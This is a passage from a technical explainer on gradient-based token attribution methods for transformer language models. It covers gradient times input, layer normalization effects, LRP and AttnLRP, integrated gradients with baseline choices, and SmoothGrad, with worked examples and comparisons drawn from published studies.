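The ripple's height alone does not determine the size of the error, because the derivative of $a\sin(kx)$ is $ak\cos(kx)$, which also grows with the frequency $k$. Replacing the ripple with $0.001\sin(5000x)$ would make it invisible on a graph, but the derivative would still swing between −4 and 6. A model can therefore give nearly identical outputs for two nearly identical inputs while its gradients at those inputs point in unrelated directions.

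The opposite failure is saturation, in which the input matters but the function has levelled off. For $f(x)=\tanh(x)$ at $x=5$, the output is 0.9999, and setting the input to zero would reduce it to zero. The derivative at $x=5$ is 0.00018, so gradient times input is only about 0.0009.

With two inputs, saturation can make deletion, as well as the gradient, miss a cause. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ with both inputs at 1. Both derivatives are zero, and removing either input alone doesn't change the output, although removing both lowers it from 1 to 0. The same happens with the model that predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast, when a person meets both conditions.

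Transformers contain many functions that level off. One is the softmax at the output, which is why probabilities make poor attribution targets when the model is confident. Attention blocks also use softmax to turn match scores between tokens into attention weights. When one token receives nearly all the weight, almost no gradient flows back through the match scores that made the model attend to it.

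### What layer normalization does to the dot product

Ripples and plateaus can occur in any neural network. Transformers also have a problem of their own, which can be derived from layer normalization in a few lines.

Let $\mathbf{z}$ be a vector that enters a layer normalization, and suppose that the rest of the model receives only the normalized result. Multiplying $\mathbf{z}$ by a positive number $c$ also multiplies its mean and standard deviation by $c$. The factor cancels, so

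$$f(c\,\mathbf{z})=f(\mathbf{z})$$

for every such $c$. Now differentiate both sides with respect to $c$. The right side does not depend on $c$, so its derivative is zero. By the chain rule, the derivative of the left side is $\nabla f(c\,\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{z}$. Setting $c=1$ gives

$$\nabla f(\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{z}=0$$

which means that gradient times input is zero for any $\mathbf{z}$ and any target. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) states the same identity for a model's weights, and the argument does not depend on whether the vector holds weights or inputs.

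In practice the result is only nearly zero, because software adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, work out what is left. They add up gradient times input over the entries of the vector before and after normalization and find

$$\sum_i C(z_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mathbf{z}]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[\mathbf{z}]}\right)\sum_j C(y_j)$$

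where $\mathbf{y}$ is the normalized vector. Achtibat and colleagues put the loss at 99% for a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, which is too mild. With those values the factor in brackets is about one in a million.

The consequences are plainest in BERT, an encoder model from 2018 that many studies of attribution use. BERT represents each token by the sum of a word embedding $\mathbf{w}$, a position embedding $\mathbf{p}$ for its place in the text, and a segment embedding $\mathbf{s}$ for which of two passages it belongs to. It normalizes this sum before doing anything else. Since the three vectors enter only through their sum, they all have the same gradient $\mathbf{g}$. The identity then gives $\mathbf{g}\cdot(\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{s})=0$, or

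$$\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{w}=-\,\mathbf{g}\cdot(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{s})$$

For example, suppose the vectors have two entries, normalization divides a vector by its length, and the target is the first entry of the result. If the sum is $(3,4)$, its length is 5 and the target is 0.6. The gradient of the target with respect to the sum is $(0.128,-0.096)$.

| Part | Vector | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
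| Word | (2, 1) | 0.160 |
| Position | (1, 2) | −0.064 |
| Segment | (0, 1) | −0.096 |
| Sum | (3, 4) | 0 |

Multiplying the gradient by the summed embedding gives every token a score of zero, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$ and rounding. Multiplying it by the word embedding alone gives scores that look reasonable, but each is the negative of the combined score for the token's position and segment embeddings. A positive score for "hate" means that the target would rise if the word embedding were slightly longer relative to the position and segment embeddings, which is a poor guide to what would happen if the word were removed.

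The cancellation affects only the dot product. Taking the L1 norm of the entry-by-entry products instead would give $(3,4)$ a score of 0.768, because the two products, 0.384 and −0.384, no longer cancel. The plain gradient also avoids the cancellation, but the length of the embedding distorts it. Doubling $\mathbf{z}$ leaves the target unchanged but halves the gradient, because a step of the same size now turns the vector through half the angle. Other things being equal, tokens with shorter embeddings therefore get larger scores.

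### Models with an unnormalized path

Llama and most other recent models normalize a copy of each vector on its way into a block and add the block's output to the original. If $N$ is the normalization and $B$ the first attention block, the vector after that block is

$$\mathbf{h}=\mathbf{x}+B(N(\mathbf{x}))$$

Llama also has no position or segment embeddings to add at the start, because it encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention blocks. Doubling the embedding $\mathbf{x}$ doubles the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so their sum changes direction. This can change the output of later layers, so the dot product need not be zero.

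The route through $N$ contributes nothing to the dot product, by the same argument as before, so gradient times input reduces to $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}f\cdot\mathbf{x}$. This score still omits whatever the first attention block did with the token, including any information it copied from the token to later positions.

The omission can even reverse the sign. Suppose that the embedding is $(1,0)$ and the block responds by adding $(0,1)$, which makes $\mathbf{h}=(1,1)$. A final normalization divides $\mathbf{h}$ by its length, and the target is the second entry of the result, about 0.71. If the block adds nothing when the embedding is zero, removing the token reduces the target to zero. But if lengthening the embedding to $(1.1,0)$ leaves the block's output unchanged, the normalization divides that output by a larger length, and the target falls to 0.67. Gradient times input is −0.35, even though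 the target's whole value depends on the token.

How much this matters depends on the relative sizes of the two terms. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) studies small transformers on a geometry task in which the overall scale of the input is irrelevant. A model that passed on only the outputs of attention blocks with normalized inputs easily became insensitive to scale. A full transformer also passed on the unnormalized input, and it compensated by producing attention outputs much longer than the vectors they were added to. If a language model did the same, the length of an embedding would hardly affect the output, and gradient times input would shrink towards zero, as it does in BERT.

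Gradient times input has performed poorly in tests on trained models. When Arras and colleagues tested whether high scores fell on the subject of a verb, it did little or no better than random scores on GPT-2 models and only modestly better on Llama 3. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025) found that ranking tokens by the length of their embedding vectors alone beat gradient times input on Llama 2 in a sentiment task.

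### Attention and double counting

Ali and colleagues identify attention as the second place where gradient times input goes wrong. A simple product shows why. Let $f=ab$ with $a=2$ and $b=3$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is 3, so $a$ scores $3 \times 2 = 6$, and $b$ also scores 6. Each score correctly estimates the effect of removing that factor, since setting either one to zero takes the output from 6 to 0, but the scores are wrong as shares of the output because they add up to 12.

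An attention block contains several heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. Leaving aside a matrix multiplication, the output of a head at position $j$ is a weighted mixture of the token vectors:

$$\mathbf{y}_j=\sum_i p_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_i$$

Token $i$ appears in this formula twice. Its vector is part of the mixture, and it also helps to determine the weight $p_{ij}$, which depends on how well a "key" computed from token $i$ matches a "query" computed from token $j$. For simplicity, Ali and colleagues assume that the vectors and match scores average to zero under the attention weights. The total score below the head then equals the total above it plus an extra term:

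$$2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},\mathbf{x})^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf{y}_j}$$

Here $q_{:j}$ denotes the match scores at position $j$, and the covariance is taken with the attention weights as probabilities. The factor of 2 arises because the keys and queries contribute equally. The extra term can have either sign, so a head can receive too much or too little credit.

One test of the theory compared the total score of each input with the model's output. For a model trained on film reviews, the totals were far from the outputs. For one trained on handwritten digits, the two were almost anticorrelated, so higher outputs tended to come with lower totals. Scores are hard to read as parts of the output when their total moves in the opposite direction, though a matching total would not prove that the individual scores are right.

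### Holding scales and attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues' remedy comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015. LRP starts with the value of the target and passes it back through the model one layer at a time. At each layer it divides the amount at every output among the inputs that produced it, keeping the total the same as far as possible. The amount that reaches a token, called its relevance, is the token's score.

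For a linear layer with outputs $z_j=\sum_i x_iw_{ij}+b_j$, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of output $j$ and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 6 and −1 to an output of 5 that has a relevance of 10, they receive 12 and −2. The bias $b_j$ keeps a share too, so the total reaching the tokens usually falls a little short of the target or exceeds it.

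For linear layers, this rule and gradient times input give the same answer. Ali and colleagues therefore make the troublesome layers linear for the purposes of the backward pass. They treat the scale in each layer normalization and the weights in each attention head as constants:

$$\mathbf{y}=\frac{\mathbf{z}-\mu(\mathbf{z})}{\left[\sqrt{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[\mathbf{z}]}\right]_{\text{const}}}\qquad\qquad \mathbf{y}_j=\sum_i[p_{ij}]_{\text{const}}\,\mathbf{x}_i$$

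In PyTorch, this means calling `detach` on the bracketed quantities and then running ordinary gradient times input. The forward pass and the prediction don't change. Scoring a film-review sentence took 0.012 seconds on average, compared with 0.017 for unmodified gradient times input, because there were fewer derivatives to compute.

In the BERT example, the scale is fixed at $1/5$ and the gradient becomes $(0.2,0)$. The scores are 0.4 for the word, 0.2 for the position and 0 for the segment, which add up to the target of 0.6. In the Llama example, a constant scale lets credit flow back through the block, and the token's score is 0.71 instead of −0.35. In tests on nine datasets, Ali and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the normalization rule, with less from the attention rule.

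Holding a quantity constant gives the gradient of an altered function, which leaves out any effect the input has through that quantity. This omission seems minor for normalization scales but is more serious for attention weights. Suppose that a prompt lists the colours of several objects and then asks about the grass. The word "grass" in the question may matter mainly because it directs attention to "green". A method that holds attention weights constant gives all the credit at that head to the tokens whose content the head copied, and none to "grass" for determining which tokens it attended to.

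AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, is a variant that keeps this credit. It does not hold attention weights constant. Where an attention weight multiplies a token's content, half of the relevance goes to each. The share that reaches the weights then passes back through the softmax to the match scores, and from there in equal halves to the queries and keys. For the softmax, the rule is

$$R_i^{\text{in}}=q_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}}-p_i\sum_jR_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

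where $q_i$ is a match score and $p_i$ the resulting weight. Arras and colleagues show that this is simply gradient times input for that step. The methods compare as follows:

| Part of the model | Gradient times input | LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | in proportion to contribution | same | same |
| Normalization scale | derivative | constant | constant |
| Activation function | derivative | all passed to its input | all passed to its input |
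| Attention weight × content | full amount to each | all to the content | half to each |
| Softmax in attention | derivative | nothing passes | derivative |

The activation functions are the simple nonlinear functions inside feed-forward blocks. Each has one input and one output, so LRP now passes the whole amount from the output to the input. Early versions, including the one Ali and colleagues tested, used the ordinary derivative here. The newer rule handles both the ripple and the plateau. If either one-input function were an activation function, its input would receive the full output, 0.97 or 0.9999, whatever the slope. For $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$, the output of 1 passes to the sum, which gives each input 0.5.

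The softmax rule does not preserve total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax over $N$ equal zeros returns $1/N$ for each, so part of its output does not come from the input. They also tried two earlier rules that do preserve the total. On a question about how high an Everest expedition climbed in 1922, the scores under those rules reached about $\pm 10^{15}$ and the heat maps looked like random noise. This happens because a match score of zero can receive some relevance, and the next step then divides by nearly zero. The scores for AttnLRP and the constant-weight method stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP gave the highest score to the token that contained the answer, while the constant-weight method concentrated on the start-of-text marker.

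Much of the apparent noise in gradient scores for language models may come from the few operations in the table that AttnLRP treats differently. For Llama 3, Arras and colleagues describe the heat maps from the plain gradient and gradient times input as very noisy and those from AttnLRP as sparse and focused. AttnLRP does no averaging, so averaging can't explain the difference. It needed an extra rule to suppress noise in image transformers, but its heat maps for language models were clean without it.

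Position embeddings also complicate the totals. In the BERT example, a third of the relevance went to the position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores for words alone cannot add up to the output in models with position embeddings. Its method gives the position its proportional share and adds that share to the token's score. For models that rotate vectors instead, such as Llama, it collects relevance from the rotations in every layer. Whether to include the position's share depends on the question, since someone asking whether a word matters wherever it stands will want only the word's share.

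Ali and colleagues used their method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained to classify film reviews. They attributed the difference between the positive and negative outputs to the input tokens and ranked the names in the reviews. Male and female names had similar distributions overall. The names that contributed most to a positive prediction included "lee", "barry" and "coen", while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" were among those that contributed most to a negative one. Some of these names belong to admired film-makers, so the model may partly have learned whose films reviewers liked.

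LXT, the library from AttnLRP's developers, includes an example for Llama. Arras and colleagues showed that AttnLRP can also be computed as a modified gradient times input. To split a product's relevance equally between its two factors, they replace the product with half of itself plus an equal half treated as a constant, which leaves the output unchanged and halves each factor's derivative. Their version ran nearly twice as fast as LXT on BERT and about 1.6 times as fast on a small Llama 3 model.

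### The leave-one-out criticism

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) disputes the rules that AttnLRP added. The paper uses the leave-one-out score as its reference. This score is how much the target falls when one token is missing, which is what gradient times input approximates.

Part of their case is algebraic. Let $f=x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that the output is 24. A program can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first, and the result is the same. If each multiplication splits relevance in half, the scores are not:

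| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to each factor, computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half to each factor, computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Scores meant to explain a function should not depend on how its operations are grouped, but AttnLRP scores can. You and colleagues confirmed this with two small attention models without softmax that computed the same function in different orders. The two models' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, while their integrated gradients scores had a correlation of exactly 1.

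The example is less damaging than it looks. In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents regrouping them, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between 24 and the other scores has a different cause, which is that leave-one-out scores for a product add up to several times the output. No method that divides the output into shares can reproduce them. Gradient times input matches the leave-one-out scores exactly here, despite its failures in real transformers.

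Their evidence from a trained model is stronger. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and compared AttnLRP with the older rule that holds attention weights constant. On short reviews, the average correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for constant weights. When they switched to constant weights one layer at a time, the gains were largest around layers 6 and 10 of the model's 12. They blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on a derivative at a single point. If several match scores are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly even, and the derivative gives little indication of how much removing one of the tokens would change the output. AttnLRP therefore reintroduces in the softmax a weakness that LRP removed from the other layers.

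On long reviews the advantage almost disappeared, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.26. Leave-one-out scores may be the wrong standard for these reviews, which tend to repeat themselves. When several words express the same opinion, the leave-one-out score of each can be close to zero. You and colleagues also tested the methods on long reviews by removing many tokens in order of score. In those tests, both forms of LRP separated important tokens from unimportant ones about twice as well as leave-one-out scores did.

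The study covers only BERT and small constructed models. It removes tokens by masking them, which risks creating unnatural inputs, and it does not test gradient times input on BERT. Achtibat and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about attention weights with Llama 2, where AttnLRP did better than constant weights in deletion tests. Both forms of LRP hold the normalization scale constant, so doing the same is the safest change to gradient times input for a developer who makes only one. Leave-one-out directly measures what would happen without one particular word, and for a text of a few dozen tokens it takes only a few dozen forward passes.

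## Integrated gradients: averaging along a path from a baseline

Ripples and plateaus can mislead a gradient because it measures the model's slope at a single point. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path. The user chooses a baseline, which is a reference input that stands for absent information, and takes gradients at points on the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method. For a token with embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ and baseline embedding $\mathbf{x}'_i$, the score is

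$$I_i=(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}f\big(\mathbf{x}'+\alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ steps:

$$I_i\approx(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}f\Big(\mathbf{x}'+\tfrac{k}{m}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\Big)$$

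With one step and a baseline of zeros, this is gradient times input. The full procedure is:

1. Choose the target, look up the input's embeddings, and choose a baseline embedding for each token.
2. Build the $m$ points on the line. All the tokens move together, so the halfway point has every embedding halfway between its baseline and its actual value.
3. Run the model forward and backward at each point. The points don't depend on one another, so the software can process them in batches.
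4. Average each token's gradients and take the dot product with $\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}'_i$.
5. Add up the scores and compare the total with $f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}')$.

The last step works because of a property called completeness, which says that the exact scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof takes one line. By the chain rule, the sum of the integrands is the derivative of $f$ along the path, so

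$$\sum_i I_i=\int_0^1\frac{d}{d\alpha}f\big(\mathbf{x}'+\alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)\,d\alpha=f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}')$$

Here is how the method handles the small functions that caused trouble earlier, with zero as the baseline:

| Function | Input | Effect of zeroing each input | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x+0.1\sin(50x)$ | 1 | 0.97 | 5.82 | 0.97 |
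| $\tanh(x)$ | 5 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |
| $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $ab$ | 2, 3 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |

In the third row, the function rises for the first half of the path and is flat for the second, so each input gets credit for half of the path.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, using a baseline of zero for both inputs. Along the straight path, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so it gets the whole score of 1. If $x_1$ moves to its final value first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ moves, so $x_2$ gets the whole score. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley values do, gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

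They justified the straight line by arguing that no other single path always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the theory with four sets of conditions, each satisfied only by integrated gradients within a given class of methods. These results don't show that the scores are useful, and complete methods of this kind have been proven to do no better than guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour.

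### Using the gap to choose the number of steps

The finite sum only approximates the integral, and the difference between the total of the scores and $f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}')$ shows how good the approximation is. For $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x)$ on the path from 0 to 1, the exact answer is 0.974:

| Steps | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.825 | 4.851 |
| 2 | 5.890 | 4.917 |
| 4 | 5.918 | 4.944 |
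| 8 | 5.930 | 4.956 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.020 |
| 32 | 0.977 | 0.003 |

A user who kept doubling the number of steps until the score stopped changing might stop at eight steps, with a score six times too large. The ripple repeats about every 0.126, so steps of 0.125 land on nearly the same steep part of every wave. The gap reveals the error immediately, and computing it requires only the outputs at the two ends of the path.

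Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, and advised adding steps if it did not. For a translation system, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps. If the outputs at the baseline and the input are nearly equal, the percentage is meaningless, and it is better to compare the error with the size of the individual scores.

A small gap is necessary for accurate token scores but doesn't guarantee them, because one token's score can be too high and another's too low by the same amount. More steps also don't necessarily produce a better ranking. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, scored film-review sentences with BERT and then removed the 20% of words with the highest scores. Going from 50 steps to 250 cut the average gap from 0.304 to 0.055, but removing the top-scoring words lowered the predicted label's probability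 by about the same amount (0.345 with 50 steps and 0.352 with 250).

Layer normalization can also concentrate almost all of the change in output in a tiny part of the path. Suppose a user of BERT takes the sum of the word, position and segment embeddings as the input and zeros as the baseline. Shrinking this sum hardly affects the normalized vector until the sum's variance is small enough for the constant $\epsilon$ to matter. If the input has a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, that happens around $\alpha=0.001$. Fifty equal steps start at $\alpha=0.02$, so they miss nearly all of the change and the scores add up to almost zero. The user can detect the problem by comparing the total score with the actual change in output, and can avoid it by scaling only the word embeddings and keeping the position and segment embeddings fixed.

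### What to use as a baseline

Integrated gradients explains the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at a baseline, so the scores depend on which baseline the user chooses. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) presents a failure case built on ReLU, an activation function that returns zero for every negative number. If the function's argument stays negative all the way from the baseline to the input, every gradient is zero and so is every score. But the output is also the same at both ends, so there is no difference to explain. To explain the output in this case, the user has to choose a baseline with a different output.

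Integrated gradients also multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and the baseline. A token whose embedding equaled the baseline would therefore score zero, however much the model depended on it.

Pictures have an obvious candidate, the black image. For text there are several, none of them obvious:

- **Zero vectors.** Sundararajan and colleagues recommended these for text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, which makes the zero vector the limit of unimportance. They conceded that no real text produces it.
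- **Padding.** Software adds padding tokens to short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. Models normally ignore these tokens, so training does little to adjust their embedding. Enguehard points out that it could lie close to some words and far from others by accident.
- **The mask token.** BERT and its relatives learn by predicting words that a mask token has replaced, so its embedding has a trained meaning. GPT-2 has no such token, and neither do most other models that generate text from left to right.
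- **An average embedding.** Schoinaki, in a bachelor's thesis on Ithaca, a model for ancient Greek inscriptions, tries the centroid of the input's own embeddings next to the zero baseline. Scores then measure departures from the average token in that text.

A fifth option is to use another real text as the baseline. Miglani and colleagues advise users of deletion methods to replace "Palm Coast" with another city, such as Seattle, rather than padding, because padding can make the input unlike natural text. The version with Seattle can also be the baseline for integrated gradients if both versions have the same number of tokens. The scores then explain the difference between the model's outputs for Palm Coast and Seattle, and words common to both versions get zero.

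Keeping structural tokens unchanged in the baseline is also worthwhile. For their translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues set every baseline embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. Those two markers therefore scored zero, and only the words received attribution.

Enguehard's results show how much the choice of baseline can matter. With DistilBERT on full-length film reviews, removing the top 20% of words lowered the predicted label's probability by 0.186 when the baseline was padding and by 0.534 when it was the mask token. Gradient times input, which has no baseline, scored about 0.08 in both sets of results, so a change in the test can't explain the difference.

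### A baseline learned in training

The objection to zero and padding baselines is that training does not teach a model to treat them as missing information. The model's output at such a baseline is therefore an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar input, and because of completeness, the attribution scores depend on it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address this by changing the model instead of searching for a better baseline.

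Their model, Steerling-8B, is an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs. It generates text by filling in masked positions. The training procedure divides each text into blocks, draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 for each block, and replaces that share of the block's tokens with a mask token. The model learns to restore the originals. It is therefore trained extensively on text in which any token, or nearly all of them, may be masked. Madsen and colleagues compute integrated gradients from the mask embedding to each token's actual embedding, with the logit of an output token as the target.

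This largely answers the objection for the baseline, but Madsen and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the whole path as made up of states the model was trained on. During training, each position holds either a token or a mask, never a vector 40% of the way from one to the other. The paper's four interpretability metrics concern the model's internal concepts, so they don't measure whether the token scores are accurate. But a user can check individual scores fairly by masking a high-scoring token and rerunning the model, because a masked token is an ordinary input for Steerling.

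The design requires training a new model. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues think masking can also be added when fine-tuning an existing model, but with weaker guarantees.

### Points that resemble no text

The path can cause problems even when the baseline is perfect. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that points on a straight line between embeddings can be far from any word's embedding. A model trained only on real embeddings may behave strangely at such points, and the average includes its gradients there.

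Liu and colleagues examined gradients along the path from a zero baseline in Llama 3.2. Their prompt led the model to describe someone as "liberal". The plain gradient highlighted "Columbia", but integrated gradients gave large scores to the earliest tokens. At $\alpha\approx0.01$, where the input is almost zero, the gradients were very large and concentrated at the start of the text, so they dominated the average. At intermediate points, the highest scores often went to words such as "and".

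Layer normalization would make gradients about a hundred times larger there, because gradients grow as embeddings shrink. The usual dot product would cancel that part of the gradient, but Liu and colleagues took the L2 norm of the entry-by-entry products, which keeps it. The distortion may therefore be smaller with the dot product.

Their deletion tests still give little reason to prefer integrated gradients on recent models. It clearly beat gradient times input in one of the twelve settings, roughly tied in five and lost in six, while taking about 20 times as much computation. They used 20 steps, which may have been too few. But *GrAInS* (2025), which uses token scores to steer a model's output, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy inputs, in both language models and models that also take images.

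Sanyal and Ren's remedy is to bend the path so that it passes near real words. Starting from the input word, their algorithm looks through the word's nearest neighbours in embedding space and picks one as an anchor. It then adjusts the anchor so that every entry lies between the corresponding entries of the word and the baseline, and repeats the search from the anchor. The score adds up the gradient at each point times the step to the next point:

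$$\sum_{k}\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}f(\mathbf{x}^{k})\cdot(\mathbf{x}_i^{k+1}-\mathbf{x}_i^{k})$$

Completeness still holds for the exact integral, because the proof works for any smooth path. In tests on three relatives of BERT and three sets of film reviews, with padding as the baseline, the method reportedly did better than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations. People shown highlighted sentences also ranked its explanations higher, which is evidence of plausibility.

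One of the paper's controls suggests that the careful search for anchors contributed little. On full-length reviews with DistilBERT, the paper's measure of the drop in log-probability was −0.446 for the straight path and −0.878 for the best version of the new path (lower is better). Picking anchors at random from the whole vocabulary gave −0.834, about 90% of the improvement over the straight path.

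Adding steps is also a problem because it lengthens the path and can widen the completeness gap. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between existing points. In one test, this reduced the gap from 4.9% to 1.9% but slightly worsened the log-probability measure. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another path near real words and reports gains on sentiment and question-answering tasks.

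### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard criticizes the straight path for a different reason. It moves all the words at once, so halfway along it the whole sentence is a blend whose meaning may have little to do with the original. His sequential integrated gradients method moves one word from the mask token to its actual embedding while keeping every other word fixed, then does the same for the next word.

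He compared the methods with both baselines. These are the average falls in the predicted label's probability after removing the top 20% of words from single sentences of film reviews (higher is better):

| Model | Baseline | Straight path | Discretized | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | padding | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.466 |
| DistilBERT | mask | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| RoBERTa | padding | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.398 |
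| RoBERTa | mask | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 |
| BERT | padding | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| BERT | mask | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |

The discretized path outperforms the straight one when the baseline is padding but does worse when it is the mask token. The same reversal appears on his other two datasets, so much of Sanyal and Ren's improvement may have come from compensating for a poor baseline. The sequential method does best throughout this table, but with the mask baseline, the straight path beat it in two of the six other combinations of model and dataset.

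The sequential method has a much simpler equivalent. Only one embedding moves, so completeness applies to each word separately:

$$I_i^{\text{seq}}=f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}\text{ with word }i\text{ masked})$$

Enguehard states this property, and the right-hand side is the leave-one-out score. He divides all the scores by a common factor, which doesn't change their order. For a 25-word sentence, 50 steps per word take 1,250 forward and backward passes to approximate what 26 forward passes give exactly. Scoring 2,000 full-length reviews for BERT took him about five days on an older graphics card. His results are good evidence for masking one word at a time, but they give no reason to compute the scores with gradients unless someone needs them for the separate entries of an embedding.

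The equivalence also gives the method the weaknesses of leave-one-out. When either of two facts is enough for the prediction, neither gets any credit, whereas moving all the words together lets both get some.

### Integrating inside the model

Several methods from 2026 apply the same formula to vectors inside the model, to follow how information moves between layers. *LIG* (2026) treats each attention block and each feed-forward block as a function with its own inputs and baseline. One of its baselines for scoring how position $i$ affects position $j$ is the vector at $j$ itself. With this baseline, the score of $j$ for itself is always zero because the input and the baseline are identical, so the method uses a zero baseline for that score instead. The measured reliance of a position on its own contents therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

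Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, propose CA-LIG, which computes integrated gradients within each transformer block. It combines them with gradients of the attention weights for the predicted class, according to *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026). The proof of completeness covers only the path integral, so combining the integral with another quantity generally loses both the guarantee and the simple check on the number of steps.

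*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a method that preserves completeness. The method runs a diffusion model with the prompt and again with the prompt masked, then integrates between the two runs' vectors at a chosen layer. At each stage of generation, the attribution scores add up to the difference the prompt makes to the model's score for its own answer. However, the attribution scores are for positions at that layer, where vectors may already mix information from several tokens, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the word at that position mattered.

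## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input

Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. SmoothGrad averages them at random points around the input, so it needs no baseline. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced it for image classifiers, whose saliency maps often highlight pixels that seem randomly chosen. They changed an image in small steps into another that looked identical to a person, and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The derivatives varied widely, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the derivative at any one point.

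For text, the noise goes into the embeddings. With noise level $\sigma$ and sample count $n$, the averaged gradient for token $i$ is

$$\bar{\mathbf{g}}_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}^{k}),\qquad \boldsymbol{\epsilon}^{k}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\sigma^2 I)$$

and the procedure is:

1. Choose the target, look up the embeddings, and choose $\sigma$ and $n$.
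2. For every entry of every embedding, draw a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and add it to the entry.
3. Run the model forward and backward on this noisy copy and keep each token's gradient vector.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh noise until there are $n$ gradients for each token, and average them.
5. Reduce each averaged vector to one score, either by taking its norm or by taking its dot product with the token's original embedding.

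Averaging over $n$ noisy copies takes $n$ forward and backward passes, which can run in batches. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists SmoothGrad as lacking completeness. Its scores have no fixed total, so a user can't use the completeness gap to check whether $n$ is large enough, as they can for the number of steps in integrated gradients.

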